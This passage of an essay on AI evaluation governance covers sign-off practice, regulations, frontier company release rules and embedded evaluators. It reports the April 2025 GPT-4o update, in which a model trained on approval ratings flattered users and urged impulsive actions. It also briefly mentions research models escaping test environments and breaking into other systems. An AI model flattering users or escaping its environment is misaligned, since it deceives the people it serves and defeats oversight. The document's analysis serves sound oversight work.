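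But the builders know things nobody else does, such as which kinds of claim the lookup tool handles badly, so their advice makes the tests harder to pass. US bank supervisors allowed for this in SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on the mathematical models banks use for decisions such as lending. SR 11-7 let developers do some of the checking, provided somebody independent reviewed their work critically. It called this review "effective challenge" and said it depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

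Influence is the easiest of these to neglect. An auditor who first sees the answer key the day before launch may find a serious mistake too late to change anything. The invented city shows its auditors the plan before anyone opens the locked test set, and lets them delay the sign-off. The auditors also approve any deviations from it, because the keeper requests them and the director may be impatient to launch.

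Small projects can't spare four people. For a tool that suggests headings for internal memos, the developer can design and run the tests, and a manager can spend an afternoon trying the tool and then approve it. The manager both challenges the results and accepts the risk, which is fine when users can see and undo every mistake. As the stakes rise, the first change should be to give the locked test set to someone other than the developer. After that, someone who doesn't report to the manager who wants the product should challenge the results. If an error could cost a life, at least one challenger should come from outside the organisation.

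### What the signatory confirms

If a director only writes "approved" under a set of slides, nobody can tell later what the director knew or agreed to. A useful sign-off covers six points.

- **Version:** the exact version of the system that the keeper tested, and anything that has changed since.
- **Plan:** the date of the plan, and whether the team followed it.
- **Deviations:** how many there were, and whether any could have affected the decision.
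- **Known failures:** what the system gets wrong, for whom, and how often.
- **Conditions:** what must be true before the release starts and while it continues.
- **Expiry:** the date on which the approval ends, and the events that end it sooner.

Known failures should appear as numbers of people as well as percentages. A score of 80% for enquiries in other languages can make it easy to overlook 800 wrong answers a month.

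Suppose the invented city's plan judges user groups by their scores, so that 80% passes, and sends any group that fails to staff. The sign-off might then read:

> The director of benefits approves version 1.3 of the assistant for all enquiries except those from people in crisis, which must go to staff. The keeper tested this version in May under the plan dated 20 April, with three recorded deviations. The only change since then corrected a closed office's address, and the keeper has rechecked it. The assistant was right on 90.8% of enquiries, compared with 88% for the phone staff. On enquiries from people in crisis, it was right on only 70%, below the pass mark of 75%. Outside that group, the city expects about 4,300 wrong answers a month, 800 of them to people who write in other languages. The release may start only after a test with 150 new crisis enquiries in which the filter misses no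 more than two and staff answer all the others within 15 minutes, day and night. Even then, up to 50 people in crisis a month may get an answer from the assistant, and about 15 of those answers may be wrong. This approval ends on 20 November, or as soon as anyone changes the model, the instructions, the tools or the filter.

The limit of two misses comes from the 5% miss rate that the city will accept. A filter that missed 5% of people in crisis would have only about a 2% chance of missing two or fewer out of 150, so passing the test is good evidence that the true rate is lower. If the city allowed three misses, such a filter's chance of passing would rise to 5.5%. The 50 people are 5% of the 1,000 who write each month. The estimate of 15 wrong answers is based on the assistant doing as well with those 50 people as it did in the test, but it may do worse on the messages that the filter misses.

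The test has to cover the whole handover, not only the filter. Correctly flagging a desperate message at two in the morning does not help the sender if the message then waits in a queue until nine.

A conditional approval is risky if nobody checks that the condition has been met. By the time the 150 enquiries are ready, the launch date may have been advertised and the people who remember the condition may be busy. In the invented city, the assistant therefore stays switched off until the auditors confirm in writing that the handover has passed.

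Without an expiry date, the approval would continue by default, even after the supplier had replaced the model, and nobody would have to decide again. But an expiry rule can be too strict. Benefit rates change every year, and if every edit to the rules ended the approval, officials would put off the edits or ignore the expiry rule. The plan can list such routine changes and attach a small test to each. For example, when rates change, the keeper could test the system on 50 questions about amounts before the edit goes live.

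### What existing rules require

The EU's AI Act comes close to requiring a signature on the results themselves. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Annex IV* requires providers to keep technical documents that include test logs and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons", also for changes planned in advance. The documents must also identify the system's version, explain why the metrics are appropriate, describe foreseeable unintended outcomes, and give the accuracy for specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. These requirements cover much of the invented city's sign-off.

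Annex IV doesn't specify who the responsible persons are, how senior they must be, or whether they may have built the system. An engineer can also truthfully sign a test report that shows terrible results without accepting the risk. The documents must include a copy of the EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider takes responsibility for the system's compliance with the Act. But a compliant system can still make mistakes that a particular city shouldn't tolerate.

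In April 2025 the US White House's Office of Management and Budget issued a memo, M-25-21, that directed federal agencies to adopt minimum risk practices for "high-impact" AI. The definition, quoted in the National Law Review, covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The practices include testing before deployment and, according to OODA Loop's *White House Orders Federal Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*, independent reviews. Agencies had a year to document their compliance.

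The memo is most useful as a model for handling exceptions. The legal summary *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* explains that an agency must safely stop using AI that doesn't comply, unless its chief AI officer waives a requirement. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* adds that agencies must track these waivers, report them to OMB and disclose them publicly. Similarly, if the director releases the assistant against the plan's decision rule, the invented city could publish the decision and the reason for it. The director may still have good grounds for an exception, but would be less likely to make one just to meet a deadline.

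The framework for British public bodies leaves the decision to senior responsible owners and governance boards. A senior responsible owner is the official who is personally accountable for a project, so everyone knows whom to ask if it goes wrong. But the same official is normally responsible for delivering the project, and so has a reason to approve it. The board therefore has to challenge the owner's judgment, which it can do only if it sees the results as well as the owner's summary.

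The bank guidance covers challenge more thoroughly than the other rules, perhaps because banks had already seen what happens when nobody questions a profitable model. Under the guidance, validators were supposed to have no stake in whether a model passed, and banks were supposed to give them suitable pay and enough standing to get a model changed.

### Who decides at the large AI companies

The largest AI companies have their own rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. They revise these rules often, so the current text may differ, but the 2025 versions show how the companies divided the work.

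| Company and version | Who prepares or advises | Who decides | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses | The board can reverse the decision |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Internal teams write reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, and other staff criticise them | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, hear of the decision before it takes effect |
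| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Teams write a safety case, an argument that the risk is acceptable | A corporate governance body that the company considers appropriate | Not specified for individual releases |

OpenAI's board had the clearest power to overrule a release. Anthropic's policy required its leaders to inform the board but not to get its approval, although a board can always replace a chief executive. In all three companies, the final decision lay with people inside the company that would profit from the release.

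These rules concern severe harms, such as help with building biological weapons, so an ordinary product update can go badly wrong without triggering them.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

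The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them individually. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the model more sycophantic, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

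Before the release, the company had three kinds of evidence about how the model behaved.

| Evidence | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good results, including on behaviour, but no release test measured sycophancy |
| A trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new model |
| Expert testers who talked to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but the testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy |

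OpenAI also ran safety evaluations that could block a release, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users. It tested for problems such as invented facts and deception too, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a launch.

The company then had to choose between the numbers and the testers' impressions. It released the update because the users in the trial had responded well, and it now describes that decision as "the wrong call". In its account, the company writes that "we" made the decision and doesn't name a person or a role.

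OpenAI monitored the release over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would do this based on testers' impressions or indirect measurements, even when user trials look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

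The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI's trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to win approval will do well in a trial that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good. The invented city would have the same problem if it tuned its assistant to residents' satisfaction scores and then used those scores to decide whether to release it.

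OpenAI's account covers only the launch that failed, so it isn't enough to show that OpenAI should have listened to its testers. OpenAI had released five major updates of GPT-4o in about a year, and the testers may have had similar doubts about some of the others, which went well. If a model seeming "slightly off" were enough to stop a release, very few updates would come out, and the testers might start to keep their doubts to themselves.

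A better response to a vague doubt is to give someone time to test it. In this case, a tester could have written a hundred messages in which a user describes an obviously bad plan, then compared the old and new models' answers. That would have taken a day or two, and would probably have exposed the fault, which was obvious within two days of the release. The evaluation plan can provide for such tests. In the invented city, any expert who grades answers may lodge an objection, and the director must answer it in writing before signing. The auditors may delay the release for up to two weeks while someone turns the objection into a test.

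### What in-house testers do better

In the GPT-4o case, the company's own staff also noticed the problem and reversed the update within days, so the case doesn't show that the judgement should be left to outsiders. The staff could see how people were using the model, and they had the authority to change its instructions on a Sunday night. An outside evaluator would have had to ask for the data and then persuade someone to act.

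In-house testers also know where to look. They remember that last month's fix broke something else, and they can search the logs for similar cases. Outsiders may never be able to run some of the best tests. OpenAI's replay of past conversations depends on private messages that it can't share, and the invented city has the same problem with its phone records.

Speed matters most during development. If the hypothetical city changes its assistant's instructions every two weeks, it can't wait a month for an outside report. So the city's own team should do nearly all of the testing on the development set, and outsiders should save their time for the locked test set and for checking the team's methods.

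Confidentiality is also a serious concern. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, part of a US government report, warns that outside access can expose trade secrets, weaken the controls that prevent misuse, and reveal personal data. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models, disclosed two security incidents in its *Update on Security at METR*. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a large amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information either time, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

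These are good reasons to choose outside evaluators carefully and limit the data they hold, but weaker reasons to exclude them altogether. A company that asks to be the only judge of its product because the evidence is secret is asking the public to trust results that no outsider can check.

### What an outside evaluator adds

An outsider can reach a different conclusion from the same evidence and publish it. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This was a difference of judgement rather than an error METR had found, but readers seldom see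 such differences in a company's own report.

Outsiders may also be the only people who can confirm that something went wrong. In *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*), Holz points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta recently disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but notes that nobody outside them could have discovered or verified what had happened.

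An evaluator's independence is of little use without access to the system. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) observes that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which makes their results less rigorous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

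Outside testers have usually received the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and nobody can test those through a chat window. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it is working towards becoming an embedded evaluator itself, but the argument is sound. Likewise, on a smaller scale, an outsider in the invented city who can only chat with the assistant can find wrong answers but can't tell whether a case arrived in the staff queue.

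Evaluators also need the right to publish, and the terms can matter a lot. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. The agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings, and METR published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

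Anthropic's reason may well be good, since speeding up competitors could be dangerous. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts would want to examine it. Without it, the public has to trust METR's reading, which is better than having to trust only Anthropic's but much worse than being able to check the evidence.

The invented city can get much of the benefit for little money. It could pay a university or another city's benefits office to regrade a random sample of the answers its own graders had marked correct, drawn in the same proportions as real enquiries. If the outsiders regrade 100 answers and find no mistakes, up to 3% of the "correct" answers could still be wrong, by the rule of three. The assistant's true score could then be as low as 88.1% (0.97 × 90.8), barely above the staff's 88%. With 300 answers and no mistakes, the limit is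 1% and the score would be at least 89.9%, apart from the usual sampling error. The contract should fix the fee in advance, whatever the outsiders find, and let them publish their result after removing personal details.

### The dispute over embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company, with access similar to an employee's. The idea gained support quickly in the autumn of 2026. Amodei (2026), who leads Anthropic, committed the company to taking in such evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei cited a precedent from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

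In October, a team from METR began receiving employee-like access at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement, under which the team will publish its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

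The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a September open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out what would make such an arrangement credible.

1. **Independence:** AI companies don't own or govern the evaluators, do no other significant business with them, and don't make payment depend on the findings.
2. **Several evaluators:** each company takes in more than one organisation, with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree.
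3. **Transparency:** evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect things such as privacy, security and intellectual property.
4. **Protection from retaliation:** evaluators keep their funding, and face no retaliatory lawsuits, if their conclusions are unflattering.
5. **Access:** evaluators see what senior employees doing the same work would see, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

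The fourth condition is probably the hardest to meet, because a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also ask them to leave. The first is also difficult. Anthropic's other evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture, which announced a large business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. Anthropic's standard is that evaluators shouldn't hold its equity or depend on it financially, and a firm of Accenture's size may well meet that. But the letter sets a stricter standard, which rules out "other significant commercial business".

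Critics doubt that the evaluators are independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where anyone who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The point about authority is a fair objection to the comparison with banking, since a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

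*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the AI Evaluator Forum, whose twelve member organisations helped to define what counts as independent. Bak-Coleman finds that the same people sit on several of their boards, and traces many of the organisations to funding from effective altruism, a movement that has given large sums to work on catastrophic risks from AI. One signatory, the head of a standards organisation, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also come under attack in Washington for their ties to the movement.

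Such ties don't show that any particular finding is wrong. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to conclude, as METR did, that the company's models may have crossed a warning threshold. Few people understand these models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those who do have worked at the companies or know people there. But the ties reduce the value of having several evaluators. Twelve organisations with the same funders and friends provide fewer than twelve independent opinions, just as related test cases count for less than unrelated ones. A company that wants an independent second opinion should look for an evaluator with different funders and different concerns.

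Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standard safety claims that somebody could check, and nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, therefore wants the evidence to be open so that researchers can develop such standards. Some years ago, METR said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not meant to claim that it was auditing anyone or providing meaningful oversight.

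If Cotra is right, employee-like access won't be enough. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure that such access produces useful results. Hugging Face's policy chief similarly says in EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the article, also signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, so the warning isn't a rejection of outside assessment.

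Auditing is easier for the invented city than for the frontier companies. Benefit law is public, experts mostly agree on the right answers, and the plan contains a claim that an outsider can confirm or refute. An auditor of the city's assistant can therefore do something close to an ordinary audit.

### Testing a system and having the power to block it

Evaluators produce evidence about a system, and whoever has the power to block it decides what happens next. People often confuse these two roles in public debate, so "independent evaluation" sounds like a guarantee that a dangerous product will stay off the market. METR can publish an alarming report about Anthropic's models, but the voluntary arrangement doesn't oblige Anthropic to act on it.

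AI companies' proposals for regulation differ on the power to block a deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares two that came out eight days apart. OpenAI's doesn't let the evaluator block a deployment, while Anthropic's, modeled on aviation safety, lets the government block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests.

A blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) separates the job of checking developers from the power to halt their systems. Accredited private organisations, supervised by the government, would check whether developers follow their safety frameworks. If serious threats to the public emerged anyway, the government could ask a court to halt a system's development or use. Requiring a court's approval would slow the decision but make the power harder to abuse, because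 officials would have to justify the halt to a judge.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and outlined a law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower advance of the most capable models. The government could also block risky training, which would let it intervene long before there was a product to release.

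Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's calls for regulation get it accused of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Large companies can absorb the cost of audits and resident evaluators more easily than small ones, and Anthropic would benefit if the rules kept competitors out. This matters for deciding who should write the rules and whom they should cover, and a law could exempt small developers or let the government choose the evaluators. But it doesn't show that a company's own tests are sufficient.

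Keeping the two roles apart also has a practical advantage. If an evaluator can stop a product, the company has a motive to show the evaluator as little as possible and to lobby over who gets the job. The company has less to fear from being open with an evaluator who can only report, but it may ignore the report. Publishing the report is a middle course, because a company that ignores a public warning will have to explain itself if the warning proves right.

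The invented city lets its auditors delay a release but not forbid it. If they still object after two weeks, the director may overrule them, but must publish both the objection and the reply. The elected council can then reverse the director's decision. The model's supplier gets a copy of the results but has no vote.
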